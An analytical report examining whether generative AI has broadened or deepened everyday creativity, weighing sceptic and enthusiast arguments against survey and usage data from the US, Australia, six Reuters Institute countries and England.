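# Has generative AI changed everyday creative expression? What surveys, usage data and experiments show

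## The claim, the opposing claim and how to test them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a request in ordinary language. Image generators came into wide public use in 2022, and within two years people were using similar tools to write stories and compose whole songs with vocals. Someone who never learned to draw can now get a watercolour-style picture of the family dog in under a minute. Artists, critics and the companies that make the tools disagree about how this has affected everyday creativity, meaning the things people make for themselves, for friends or as a hobby, rather than professional or historically important work.

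Sceptics argue that lack of skill was never the main obstacle to most people expressing themselves. Image generation has become nearly perfect and very cheap, they say, so if skill had been the obstacle, we should have seen many more people making things since 2022, or the same people making bolder and more personal ones. Sceptics see a huge number of new images but neither of these changes. They conclude that people lacked something they wanted to express, or the time and patience to work at it, and that image generators don't provide these.

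Joel Simon, who started the picture-making site Artbreeder in 2018, defends the half of this position that concerns depth. In *Beyond Slop*, he complains that generated pictures resemble one another more than they resemble the work of the people who asked for them. (Slop usually means cheap AI-made content published in bulk with little care for quality.) He blames the design of the tools, which take a description and return a finished picture. Artbreeder's history suggests that users are partly responsible too. They crossed existing images to "breed" new ones, and the early results were strange hybrids that nobody would have thought to request. After the site went viral on TikTok in 2020 and added models for portraits, many users turned to recreating existing characters.

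Two weeks after OpenAI launched its video app Sora, the newsletter company Every made a version of the claim about video. The subheading of *OpenAI Made Video Creation Effortless* (2025) said that the creative barriers had gone, yet "our feeds tell a different story about human imagination". A bleaker version of the claim is that everyday creativity is shrinking. In *These nightmarish REAL restaurant menus show that AI is killing folk graphic design*, Foley (2026) misses the days of bad Photoshop. A restaurant menu is a borderline example of everyday creativity, since its maker wants customers, but people could also start ordering slick birthday cards and school posters from AI instead of making clumsy ones by hand.

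### The case that the tools democratise creativity

Kevin Kelly, Wired's founding executive editor, made the opposing claim in a 2022 essay for the magazine, reposted by The Broodle. He wrote that most users of the new generators were not professional artists, "and that's the point". People could now "conjure up everyday acts of creativity on demand". He expected generated pictures to appear mostly where there had been none before, such as in a text-only newsletter whose writer could neither draw nor pay an illustrator. He used photography as a precedent. Smartphones gave almost everyone a camera, yet the number of professional photographers in the United States rose from 160,000 in 2002 to 230,000 in 2021.

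The essay's account of private image-making bears on the sceptic's case. David Holz, who founded the image generator Midjourney, told Kelly that "a huge portion of the entire usage is basically art therapy", and Kelly describes people picturing an animal heaven after the death of a dog. Kelly also guessed that 99 percent of generated images would only ever be seen by the person who asked for them. If that is anywhere near right, the social media feeds on which Simon and Every both rely hold a small and unrepresentative sample of what people make.

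The heads of the companies make broader promises. Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the song generator Suno, said in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, that AI "actually lets everybody be creative in almost any domain". He says people use Suno mainly because they enjoy making songs, and seldom take the results anywhere else. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects quality to rise as well. In *Sora 2*, his post for the launch of the video app, he wrote that "creativity could be about to go through a Cambrian explosion". PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) quoted the line the next day. In the same post, Altman acknowledged a fear that sceptics share, writing that he could easily imagine video generation ending in a "slop feed" that software tunes to hold attention.

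These men sell the tools, so their claims need checking, but their financial interest isn't evidence that the claims are false. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), a study of the stories told about the technology, argues that the dominant vision of AI in the arts is partial and comes mostly from people who are not artists.

Both camps could also be right, if millions of newcomers are making pictures but the pictures are shallow. We therefore need to distinguish broadening from deepening. Broadening means that more people make things, or that the same people make more kinds of things. Deepening means that people make more original or more skilled work, or invest more of themselves in it. Kelly's argument is mainly about broadening, and Simon's is mainly about deepening.

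### How good the generators have become

The sceptical argument needs its premise. If the tools were still crude, the absence of a flowering would prove little.

Image generators were crude in 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 appeared in April of that year, Midjourney opened to the public in July and Stable Diffusion followed in August. The generators accepted requests about as long as a long tweet, and beyond that, Kelly reported, "the image turns to mush". Users could easily get surprising pictures but struggled to get the ones they asked for, and a distinctive image could take 50 steps and a final pass in Photoshop. In The Conversation, the founder of Playform, an AI art platform, described a survey of more than 500 artists and designers who had used this generation of tools. They rated their control over the result between 4 and 5 out of 10, and half found the output interesting but not good enough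 to use in their own practice.

The large jump in image generation came in 2025. In March, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Everything Is Remix's *AI image generation has arrived* called it the first image generator that was "a genuine tool", citing legible lettering and portraits of ordinary-looking people rather than fashion models. Google's Nano Banana followed in August. Haofan Wang's *The Turning Point in Image Generation* treats that release as the end of an era in research, with most of the core tasks largely solved. OpenAI released GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026), the company promised that Images 2.0 would follow instructions more closely and produce more detail, a wider range of styles and text in several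 languages. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Visual Reasoning* reports that Altman compared the step to going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 at once.

OpenAI has released two more versions since. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from September, reports more than 3 billion images a week. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, reports 4 billion and says that the quickest setting can return a picture in about six seconds. Kelly counted 20 million images a day across four services in 2022, and one company's users now make nearly thirty times as many. That growth is good evidence that making images has become cheaper and easier, but it is very little evidence about creativity, because the total includes advertising, product shots, diagrams for work and every discarded attempt.

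In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements on whether a picture was real or generated. They were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes. The players were volunteers who knew that some of the pictures were fake, so people scrolling past an image without suspicion probably do worse. The quiz also predates Images 2.0, so it did not test whether people can recognise that model's pictures.

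So the premise holds for realism and cost, but it is less secure as a claim about creative tools. It is easy to get a realistic picture of a dog on a beach. Getting the picture someone has in mind, with a particular dog in a particular light, can still take many rounds, though newer models follow edits far better than those of 2022. Simon adds that researchers score generators mainly on image quality and on how well the picture matches the request. Neither score measures whether a person could develop a recognisable style with the tool. A generator could get full marks on both even if its users' pictures all look alike, so a sceptic who argues that generators are "nearly perfect" has to specify which ability they mean.

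### Effort, choice and meaning

One objection to the democratising claim is that effort and choice make expression meaningful, so a tool that removes them removes the point of the activity. This objection cannot be resolved by counting users.

Ge Wang, who teaches music and computer science at Stanford, made the case after Shulman said on another podcast that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". Shulman wanted to give "everybody the joys of creating music" without the years of practice, according to 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don't Like Making Music*. Wang (2025), in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable*, grants that practice is often unpleasant, but compares it to climbing a mountain, which people do despite the blisters, and compares Suno to a seller of helicopter tickets. His deeper point is that a person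 begins a song with a vague idea and finds out what she means by trying things, failing and changing them. If she skips that work, he argues, she skips most of the thinking and gets back a polished version of the vague idea. Wang also fears that unused abilities will wither, and that services like Suno are training people to be consumers while claiming to make them artists. He does not want the tools banned. "There should be room for that, too", he writes of AI art, provided there is also room for slow human labour.

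In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang calls art "a concentrated form of intention" and says that generative AI dilutes it, because the user puts in little and gets out a lot. A twenty-word prompt specifies a handful of a picture's details, and the software fills in thousands more. Chiang borrows a term from interface design, degrees of freedom, for the number of things a user can control independently. A pilot's yoke needs more of them than a steering wheel because an aeroplane can move in more ways than a car. Images can vary in an enormous number of ways, and Photoshop lets its user control many more of them than a short text prompt does. Chiang accepts AI as a source of ideas, on a par with a tarot deck, as long as the writer then does the writing. He was making the same case in the spring of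 2026, according to Columbia's Asian American Initiative's *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026). Heydon (2026), in *The AI Artist Paradox*, starts from similar premises and reaches a harsher conclusion, that the generator is somebody else's artwork and whoever types the prompt is only consuming it.

Part of Chiang's case concerns audiences. He imagines a machine that produces a moving image at every press of a button, and doubts that anyone could feel rapture at each one when they know the next is a press away. He may well be right about museums, but his point matters less for everyday creativity, where the audience is often one or two people who know the maker. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he had just made two songs with his five-year-old. He said that almost nobody on the planet would want to hear them, but called them "really meaningful to me".

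Defenders also dispute how much effort is involved. Kelly argues that good generated images take dozens of rounds of varying, rejecting, extending and repairing, sometimes over days. On this view, the user's creative work is curation, which means choosing, ordering and refining outputs. Chiang's argument allows for this, since he says that prompts offer too little control *if they are short*, and a user who makes two hundred corrections is making a choice each time. But Kelly was describing power users, and his essay includes no measurements of how ordinary users behave.

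Shulman's other reply is that people enjoy cooking even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only the product matters, but it doesn't answer Wang. The example supports her view, because home cooks make the meal themselves, while typing a prompt is closer to ordering takeout. Shulman has since retreated from the remark that began the dispute. He told Billboard he wished he had "chosen different words", according to Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*, and WBUR (2026) reports that playing in bands gave him some of the best moments of his life.

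In another reply, *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but found this puzzling, and rejected Chiang's view that the technology rules out art in principle.

Much of the dispute is about things one could observe, such as how many attempts a typical user makes before stopping, whether she changes the picture or takes the first one, and what she would have done without the tool. Wang's worry about withering skills applies to her if she would have picked up a guitar, but not if she would have done nothing, because then she has lost no practice. The remaining disagreement is about value, which surveys will not settle.

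### Four levels of creativity

Part of the confusion comes from the word itself. Kelly distinguishes "uppercase" creativity, the kind that changes a field, from the "lowercase" kind, and says that generators deliver the second. But his lowercase examples are logos, book covers and film sets, which are mostly the work of trained professionals. The psychologists James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto (2009), in *Beyond Big and Little*, offered a finer scale, with four levels:

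- **Mini-c** is an idea or interpretation that is new and meaningful to the person who has it, whether or not anyone else would notice. A child who discovers that blue and yellow make green is at this level.
- **Little-c** is the creativity of daily life and hobbies, which other people can recognise: a home-made costume, a funny poem for a retirement party.
- **Pro-c** is the creativity of trained people working at a professional standard, without lasting fame.
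- **Big-C** is work that changes a field and that later generations still value.

Everyday creativity covers the first two levels. The scale also describes how private insights grow into work that others value and, for some people, after years of practice, into professional work. In these terms, Wang fears that generators let people produce work that looks like Pro-c without making the mini-c discoveries along the way.

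The levels describe people and their work together, but generative AI can make the work look far more skilled than the person who asked for it. Suppose a man asks for a picture of his sister as an astronaut, for her birthday. The image looks professional. His own contribution is an affectionate idea, which is mini-c, or little-c if the family finds it funny. Grading only the image would credit him with the software's skill, but dismissing it because software made it would overlook his idea. Any test of deepening has to measure the quality of the work separately from the person's contribution.

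### What would count as evidence

Broadening and deepening each lead to predictions that could fail.

| Possible change | Observations in favour | Observations against |
|---|---|---|
| Broadening: more people make things | The share of the population that makes art rises above its earlier trend, with newcomers among the makers | The share stays flat or falls while use of the tools grows |
| Broadening: the same people make more kinds of things | People who only wrote begin to illustrate or compose as well, and keep at it | New activities push out old ones, or interest fades after a few tries |
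| Deepening: originality | People's works become more surprising and more distinct from one another | Works by different people grow more alike, even where judges rate each one higher |
| Deepening: skill | People who have used the tools also do better without them | The improvement disappears along with the tool |
| Deepening: investment | People revise, return to a project and give the result to someone | People take the first output and never open it again |

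The growing likeness in the third row is called homogenisation. It can occur even when quality is higher, so average quality alone cannot settle the question.

Sceptics argue that generative AI has not changed everyday creative expression, and a lack of change is hard to show. A flat survey result might mean that nothing happened, that the questions did not cover typing a prompt, or that gains in one group cancelled losses in another. Enthusiasts need to show that AI caused any rise since 2022, which may instead continue an older trend or reflect the recovery from the pandemic. Linking the rise to AI would require a comparison with people who did not use the tools, or with a forecast from earlier years.

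Population surveys are the natural evidence for broadening. Arts surveys measure creative participation, the share of a population that made or performed any art in a stated period. The best of them use a probability sample, which draws people at random from the whole population, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. Opt-in panels instead consist of volunteers, who often receive small payments for answering questions. Panels are quick and cheap, and pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and sex, but weighting cannot fully correct for other differences between people who join and people who don't. The error may be large on a subject like AI, because keen internet users are more likely both to join online panels and to adopt AI.

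A usage log is a company's record of what people asked a system to do, usually sorted into categories by software. Logs capture behaviour that people forget or misreport, at a scale no survey reaches. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026. That category includes analysing and finding pictures as well as making them, and the figure is a share of messages, not of people. Shulman's statement that 90 percent of Suno's users create something on any given day counts only people who opened Suno that day, most of whom wanted a song. Neither company's log shows who has stopped drawing, or who would otherwise have made a birthday card by hand.

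## How many people say they use AI to make things

About a third of American adults have made a picture with AI at least once, according to two polls from early 2026. Far fewer have used it to make a poem, a song or a video. The share who have made pictures is also much lower when pollsters ask only about the past week, or only about art made outside work and study.

### Two American polls

In January 2026 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked about AI use in a national survey run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The survey used a probability sample, because NORC recruits its AmeriSpeak panel from randomly chosen households. Of the 3,695 panel members invited, 1,144 (31%) completed the survey. NORC asked how often they used an AI tool for each of twelve tasks "for work, school, or personal interest", from daily to never. Fuqua and Townsend report in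 *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* that 36% had used AI to generate an image, 31% to brainstorm a creative idea and 16% to create a poem or song. More people had used it to learn about the history of something (46%), to revise their own writing (44%) or to write a paragraph or more (40%). With a sample of this size, the image figure has a margin of error of about three points in either direction.

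Adults aged 60 and over were the least likely to have tried each task, and more than 70% of them had never generated an image. Graduates were about twice as likely as other people to use AI at least weekly to write, revise or summarise text, but Fuqua and Townsend found no such link for the other tasks, including making images and songs. This mildly supports the view that the tools democratise creativity, since making images doesn't seem to be mainly a pastime of graduates. The evidence would be stronger if NORC had also asked whether people who used the tools had drawn, painted or played an instrument before.

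For the second poll, *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,082 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel between 1 and 5 April 2026. It showed each person 15 tasks from a list of 23 and asked whether they had ever used AI for them. People who had not used AI for a task could say whether they would consider it. About 700 people answered for each task, so the margin of error for a single task can reach about five percentage points, compared with the 3.9 that YouGov gives for the whole sample.

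| Task | Have done it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amuse yourself | 35% | 22% | 34% |
| Create or edit images | 31% | 26% | 37% |
| Generate creative ideas | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Get help learning a new skill or hobby | 23% | 39% | 30% |
| Generate poetry or lyrics | 13% | 24% | 56% |
| Create or edit video | 13% | 32% | 49% |
| Create or edit audio | 12% | 30% | 51% |

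The remaining respondents were not sure. "Amuse yourself" is a broad category that includes teasing a chatbot as well as making funny pictures.

The last column gives sceptics some support. Image generators have been free to try for more than a year, yet more people rule out using one than have used one. Even more people rule out using AI for poetry, and of the 23 tasks, only companionship is ruled out by more. If lack of skill had been holding most people back, we would expect more of them to be curious about a tool that supplies it. But refusing to use AI doesn't show that someone has nothing to express, since people who paint every Sunday or dislike AI companies might also refuse.

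### Art outside work and study in Australia

Creative Australia, the national arts funding body, has surveyed the public about the arts roughly every three years since 2009. It added six questions on AI to the 2025 survey, after focus groups on the subject. For the *National Arts Participation Survey (NAPS) 2025* (2026), Lonergan Research collected answers from 9,065 people aged 15 and over between July and October 2025, nearly all of them from an online consumer panel. The firm set quotas for age, gender and location, and weighted the results to correct for extra interviews in some states and territories. It did not ask about use of AI tools in 68 face-to-face interviews with First Nations Australians, so 8,997 people answered that question. The large sample keeps random error small, but people who choose to join a survey panel may differ from the wider public.

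The question about use was narrower than the American ones. It asked whether people had "personally used AI tools" for any of a list of purposes in the last 12 months, excluding work and study. Forty percent ticked at least one:

- 16% had experimented with AI art tools out of curiosity or for fun
- 15% had looked for creative ideas or inspiration
- 10% had made visual art or illustrations
- 10% had written stories, poems or other creative pieces
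- 9% had edited or refined their own art
- 7% had generated or edited videos
- 5% had made music or sounds
- 4% had made interactive games

Creative Australia's press release *More Australians attending arts than ever, but cost is a growing barrier* (2026) reported that two in five Australians had used AI tools "to create art or generate ideas". The share who had made art with AI is smaller. People could tick several purposes, and the average user ticked about two. The options for visual art, writing, video, music and games add up to 36%, so the share who had used AI for at least one of these is between 10%, if the answers overlapped as much as possible, and 36%, if nobody ticked more than one.

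The other 60% chose an option that read "I'm not interested or don't know how to use these tools". This combines people who don't want to use the tools with people who don't know how, the most important distinction for the debate. A separate question helps a little. Asked to rate their interest in using AI to create art from 0 to 10, half of Australians gave a score of 3 or below and a quarter gave 7 or above. So at least a tenth of the population chose the "not interested or don't know how" option but rated their interest at 4 or above. Some of them may be the would-be makers that enthusiasts describe.

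Just before the AI questions, Creative Australia asked whether people had used "a digital platform" to make things, again outside work and study, and only 28% had. AI tools are digital platforms, so the 40% probably includes many people who had tried a tool or asked it for ideas but didn't think of themselves as having made anything. It is harder to explain why 10% had used AI for creative writing when only 9% had used any digital platform for it. Taken literally, these figures would mean that everyone who used a digital platform for creative writing also used AI. Respondents must have read the two questions differently, so differences of a few points between items in this survey shouldn't be given much weight.

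Creative Australia also compared interest in making art with AI among different groups in the Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra. A quarter of all residents were interested, compared with 31% of those who already made visual art or craft, 35% of those who made music and 40% of those who did creative writing. These groups are small, since only 270 people in the territory's sample had made any art. The pattern is consistent with AI tools appealing most to people who already make things, which would limit how much the tools broaden participation.

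Australians are also wary of the results. Seventy-three percent question whether AI-generated content can be "real" or authentic, 82% think artists should disclose its use, and 53% think artists should not use AI tools at all. Since 40% have used the tools, at least 13% of the population must have both used them and doubted the output. Creative Australia's summary of the findings, *Creative Transformations* (2026), describes this as a tension between what people do themselves and what they think as audiences. The two attitudes are compatible, though, since a father can enjoy making a silly song for his daughter without thinking it belongs on the radio.

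When Australians picked their top three concerns about generative AI, 37% chose originality and authenticity, 37% chose artists' jobs and 33% chose the loss of traditional skills, which is close to Ge Wang's worry that unused abilities will wither. Only 15% chose low-quality art. For the top three benefits, 43% chose help with ideas and 39% chose speed, compared with 26% for new forms of creative expression and 22% for accessibility.

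### Weekly use in six countries

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, asked people what they had used generative AI for in the last week. For the institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025, repeating a survey from 2024. A week is easier to remember than a year, and the question leaves out anyone who tried a tool once and lost interest. The samples come from opt-in panels, and the institute treats differences of two points or less as meaningless.

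In 2024, making media was the most common use of AI, with 14% of people doing it each week, compared with 11% who used AI to get information. "Media" here includes text and computer code, so writing an email counts. A year later, making media had risen to 21%, but getting information had overtaken it at 24%. The share making images rose from 5% to 9%, which the institute suggests may be because more services began to offer free image generation. Video stayed at about 3% and audio at about 2%. The interviews ended before OpenAI released its Sora app and Google released Nano Banana, so the video and image figures are probably too low for late 2026.

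Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) extended the survey to nine countries. YouGov interviewed people between mid-August and late September, according to fg-zettelkasten's reading notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Felix Simon, who co-wrote the study, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that weekly use of AI in the original six countries rose from 34% in 2025 to 51%. Use for getting information rose to 38%. Asked why they used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason.

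More people are therefore using AI every week, and it is worth asking whether the typical user also makes more with it. Dividing each activity by the total number of weekly users gives a rough answer:

| Share of weekly AI users who, in the last week, ... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| made an image | 28% | 26% |
| made media of any kind | 78% | 62% |
| got information | 61% | 71% |

The published figures are rounded averages across countries, so these ratios could easily be off by several points. Still, the share of users who made an image barely changed. Image-making grew almost entirely because more people were using AI at all. The share using AI to get information kept rising, reaching about three quarters of weekly users by 2026. People who started using AI between 2024 and 2025 seem to have come more for information than to make things.

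These ratios are consistent with expression being a side use of a technology that people want for other reasons, but the share of the whole population making images with AI in a given week still nearly doubled in about a year. That increase matters more for judging whether creative expression has broadened, because it measures how many people take part. The Reuters Institute warns that the line between getting information and making media is fuzzy, since a chatbot creates text whenever it answers a question.

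### Why the image figures run from 9% to 36%

Anyone who quotes a single figure for how many people make pictures with AI can choose from a wide range.

| Survey | Interviews | Activity | Period | Work or study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, reported by Fuqua and Townsend | January 2026, US | Generate an image | Ever | Included | 36% |
| YouGov | April 2026, US | Create or edit images | Ever | Not mentioned | 31% |
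| Creative Australia | July–October 2025 | Create or generate visual art or illustrations | Past 12 months | Excluded | 10% |
| Reuters Institute | June–July 2025, six countries | Create an image | Past week | Not mentioned | 9% |

The five-point gap between the American polls could be due to chance, given the size of their samples. YouGov's figure was the lower one, even though its question also covered editing, its interviews came three months later and its panel was opt-in, all of which would probably raise the figure. The closeness of the two results suggests that about a third of American adults had made an AI image at least once by early 2026.

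Several differences contribute to the 26-point gap between NORC and Creative Australia. The longer period covered by NORC's question probably explains only a small part. Most people first came across image generators recently, so most of those who had ever used one by January 2026 had probably done so within the past year. Timing also explains some of the gap. Weekly AI use in the six Reuters countries grew by half between mid-2025 and September 2026. If image-making grew at the same pace, NORC's figure would have been roughly 31% instead of 36% at the time of the Australian survey.

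Excluding work and study probably makes a larger difference. Many people's first AI picture is an illustration for a slide or a school project, which NORC's question included but Creative Australia's did not. In YouGov's poll, 29% had used AI for some kind of work-related task. No one has asked the same people both versions of the question, so nobody knows by how many percentage points the exclusion lowers the result.

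The word "art" must also affect the answers. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people had made an AI image in a single week, close to the 10% of Australians who reported making visual art with AI in a whole year. The countries differ, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone who makes AI images does so every week. More likely, many Australians had made an image they would not call art or an illustration, such as a joke picture of a colleague. Some of them would have ticked "out of curiosity or for fun" instead, and people who had altered a photograph could have ticked the option for editing. Between 16% and 35% of Australians ticked at least one of the options for visual art, curiosity and editing, depending on how much the groups overlap. The upper end is close to NORC's figure.

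National differences may also contribute to the gap, though these surveys cannot isolate their effect. The type of sample does not explain the gap well, because opt-in panels should overstate AI use, yet Creative Australia used one and got a far lower figure than NORC did with a probability sample.

Questions about ideas vary in a similar way. NORC found that 31% had used AI to brainstorm a creative idea, and YouGov found that 29% had used it to generate creative ideas. In Australia, 15% had done so in the past year outside work and study. The US Census Bureau asked in June 2025 whether *anyone in the household* had used AI in the past two months, and 22.9% reported brainstorming or generating ideas, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. One teenager using AI for homework is enough for a household to count, but a parent answering the survey may not know about it. The bureau's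 question also didn't specify *creative* ideas, so planning a holiday would count.

Wording can make a large difference even within one poll. In a YouGov poll, 24% of Americans said they had ever used AI to "draft or proofread written content". Later in the same questionnaire, YouGov asked how often they used AI tools to help them write, and 41% gave an answer other than "never" or "not sure". Answers to a follow-up question explain much of the difference. About half of those who used AI for writing had used it for research, and about half for generating ideas, which doesn't necessarily mean they had AI produce or correct any text.

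### Surveys of people who already make things

The largest percentages come from surveys that exclude most of the population. Adobe, which sells Photoshop and its own generative tools, announced that 86% of creators use creative generative AI in their work. The polling firm Harris surveyed more than 16,000 creators in eight countries in September 2025, focusing on emerging and semi-professional creators from younger generations (Çıtak, 2026, *Adobe report finds 86% of creators now use generative AI in workflows*). These creators already make images, videos or audio, often hoping for an audience or an income. They use AI for brainstorming and editing as well as for generating finished content.

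Adobe has a commercial reason to publicise a high figure, but the figure may well be accurate for the people Harris asked. It is misleading when repeated as a fact about the public. In the Australian Capital Territory, 6% of residents described themselves as online content creators or influencers. If the same were true of a whole country, and 86% of those creators used generative AI, creators who used it would make up about 5% of the population. Adobe probably defines creators more broadly, so this calculation only illustrates how 86% of creators and 10% of the public could both be true.

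*New Zealand creatives embrace digital tools* (2026), from Manatū Taonga Ministry for Culture & Heritage, reports that 65% of creatives who use digital tools now use generative AI. This figure, too, covers only people who make things, and it leaves out those who don't use digital tools. Nearly half use the tools to support or refine ideas, one in three to produce creative work and 14% to share it with a wider audience. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are shares of the AI users or of all the digital creatives. About a fifth of digital creatives produce work with AI if the shares refer to AI users, and a third do if they refer to all digital creatives.

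On either reading, more of them use the tools for ideas than for finished work. Among the Australian public, too, more people used AI to look for ideas (15%) than to make visual art (10%). Even Ted Chiang accepts AI as a source of ideas, so some of the reported use falls outside the dispute over whether typing a prompt counts as making something.

Both surveys included only people who already made things, so neither can show broadening in the sense of more people becoming makers. They are better suited to the other kind of broadening, in which the same people take up new kinds of work, but to detect it Adobe or the ministry would have to ask what each person made before using AI and follow them over time.

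### How often, and with how much care

The 36% in NORC's poll may include people who tried AI once in 2023 as well as people who use it every evening. NORC's results for text suggest that occasional use is more common. Forty percent had used AI to write a paragraph or more, but only 15% did so at least weekly. YouGov found that 16% used AI to help them write at least weekly and 7% monthly, while 18% chose "rarely", the largest group among those who used it at all. For images, the nearest comparable figure is the Reuters Institute's finding of 9% weekly use in 2025.

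Heavy use is rare and usually spans many kinds of tasks. Fuqua and Townsend classed between 1% and 6% of Americans as high-intensity users, depending on the cutoff. On average, they used AI every week for at least nine of the survey's twelve tasks, from mathematics to translation. People who typically used AI monthly or less did so for only two tasks. Some of the heaviest users may have begun making several new kinds of things, as the broadening claim predicts, but the sample of 1,144 included too few of them to show much about their habits.

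People's reports of how often they use AI are also unreliable. Few could say how many pictures they made in the past year. Some don't realise that a photo app or design program used AI, and others call every filter AI. In a survey about the arts, a few may not admit to a habit that most people in their country view with suspicion.

Surveys reveal even less about depth. YouGov's question to people who use AI for writing comes closest. Twenty-two percent had let it write entire documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% had sent such documents without editing. People could choose both answers, and most of these texts were probably emails, so the results don't show how people use AI for something more personal, such as a poem for a friend's wedding. In the same poll, 23% had used AI to help them learn a skill or hobby. Some of them may have improved their own abilities, which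 would count as deepening, but YouGov did not ask whether they learned anything.

None of the surveys here measured how much people invested in the work, though pollsters could do this fairly easily. They could ask about the last picture someone made with AI, including how many versions the person tried, whether they changed it by hand, whether they kept it and whom they showed it to. Pollsters also didn't ask what people would have done without the tool. That matters a great deal for home-made birthday cards, because a woman who used to draw her cards and now generates them counts as one AI image-maker, just like a man who had never made a card before.

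## Whether more people make art than before

Arts surveys track how many people make art more directly than polls about AI use do, because they cover work made with any tool and public bodies repeat them every few years. Australia, England and the United States all run one. Only the Australian survey has reasonably comparable figures from both before the pandemic and after image generators became good, and they show no rise in the share of people who make art.

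### Australia

The last three Australian surveys allow a comparison of art-making before and after many people had tried AI tools. Interviews for the first took place in November and December 2019, just before the pandemic. The main interviews for the second took place in September and October 2022, weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, so they covered a year in which hardly anyone had used an image generator. By the third, in 2025, 40% of Australians had tried AI tools for art or ideas.

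Creative participation barely moved over those six years. It was 45% in 2019, according to *Creating Our Future* (2020) by the Australia Council for the Arts, now called Creative Australia. Creative Australia reported 44% for 2022 in *Creating Value* (2023), and 43%, or about nine million people, for 2025. Each survey had about 9,000 respondents, so a one-point difference between consecutive surveys could be due to chance.

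Tables from the 2025 survey imply a different figure, 39%, because they use a narrower definition. Creative Australia began by asking whether people had made or taken part in visual arts and craft, music, creative writing, dance or theatre, and 61% chose "none of these". The headline figure also counts people who took part in the arts in other ways. In the previous survey, these were making art to engage with one's own cultural background, joining an arts activity in a community setting, and working on a community arts project, according to Lonergan Research's *National Arts Participation Survey 2022* (2023).

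The four extra points probably come from the community activities. Lonergan seems to have asked the question about cultural background only of people who had already named an art form, so it could not have added anyone. A man who helps at a community theatre but doesn't think of himself as making theatre would count towards the 43% but not the 39%.

The three headline figures may not all use the wider definition. For the Australian Capital Territory, Lonergan Research reported a 2022 figure of 44% under that definition, but the territory's 2025 report gives 44% as the narrow figure for 2022 and 49% as the wide one. If the national figure for 2022 was mislabelled in the same way, the comparable 2025 figure would be 39%, and participation would have fallen by five points instead of one.

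Individual activities were flat or slightly down as well.

| Share of Australians who did this in the past year | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Painting, drawing, printmaking or street art | 11% | 11% |
| Craft | 10% | 9% |
| Photography | 10% | 8% |
| Digital or video art | 5% | 5% |
| Writing a novel or short story | 6% | 5% |
| Writing poetry | 5% | 4% |
| Playing an instrument | 10% | 8% |
| Contemporary dance | 3% | 3% |

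The figure for digital or video art did not change, though that is where new picture-makers would most likely show up if generators had created many of them. The figures also give little support to the claim that everyday creativity is shrinking. As many Australians painted or drew in 2025 as in 2019, and the declines in other activities are only one or two points.

The evidence of an increase looks stronger in the Australian Capital Territory, where the share of people making digital or video art doubled from 4% in 2022 to 8% in 2025, although overall participation on the narrow definition was flat, at 44% and 43%. In a sample of just over 600 people, the number making digital or video art rose from about 25 to about 49. An increase that large would seldom occur by chance in a single comparison, but Creative Australia compared the two years on dozens of measures, and a few of those will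 rise sharply by chance.

The territory's visual artists also seem to be making more kinds of art. The share of residents who made any visual art or craft hardly changed (25% in 2022 and 26% in 2025), but painting, photography and digital art all grew. Dividing the total for the separate activities by the number of makers gives an average of about 1.6 activities each in 2022 and 1.8 in 2025. This is consistent with the second kind of broadening, in which the same people make more kinds of things. AI may have contributed, since residents of the territory are somewhat more likely than other Australians to have used AI tools for creative purposes (46% against 40%). But the same calculation for the whole country gives about 1.7 activities in both 2019 and 2025, so the pattern may be local or due to chance.

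### England

Data from the Participation Survey, run by the UK government's culture department (DCMS), appear to show a large rise in creative activity in England. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of people making music, or performing drama or dance, nearly doubled, according to South West Londoner's *Hands-on creativity is rising across all platforms, DCMS data finds*. Writing stories, plays and poetry rose by half, painting and drawing by more than 40%, and crafts by about a third. The article doesn't give the percentages behind these changes, so a share that nearly doubled could have gone from 4% to just under 8%, or from 20% to just under 40%.

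The article credits a wish to get away from screens, which is almost the opposite of an AI effect. The pandemic is another likely cause. DCMS began the survey in 2021/22 and asks about the previous 12 months, so many of the first respondents described a period that included lockdown. DCMS's *Participation Survey 2021/22 Annual Technical Note* (2022) says it is unclear how the pandemic affected the answers.

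The recovery was large even in activities that have nothing to do with AI. The share of adults who visited a museum or gallery in person rose from 24% in 2021/22 to 43% two years later, according to DCMS's *Headline findings for the Participation Survey (April 2024 to March 2025)* (2025), and the share who visited a library rose from 15% to 25%. Both rises are proportionally larger than those South West Londoner reports for writing, painting and crafts.

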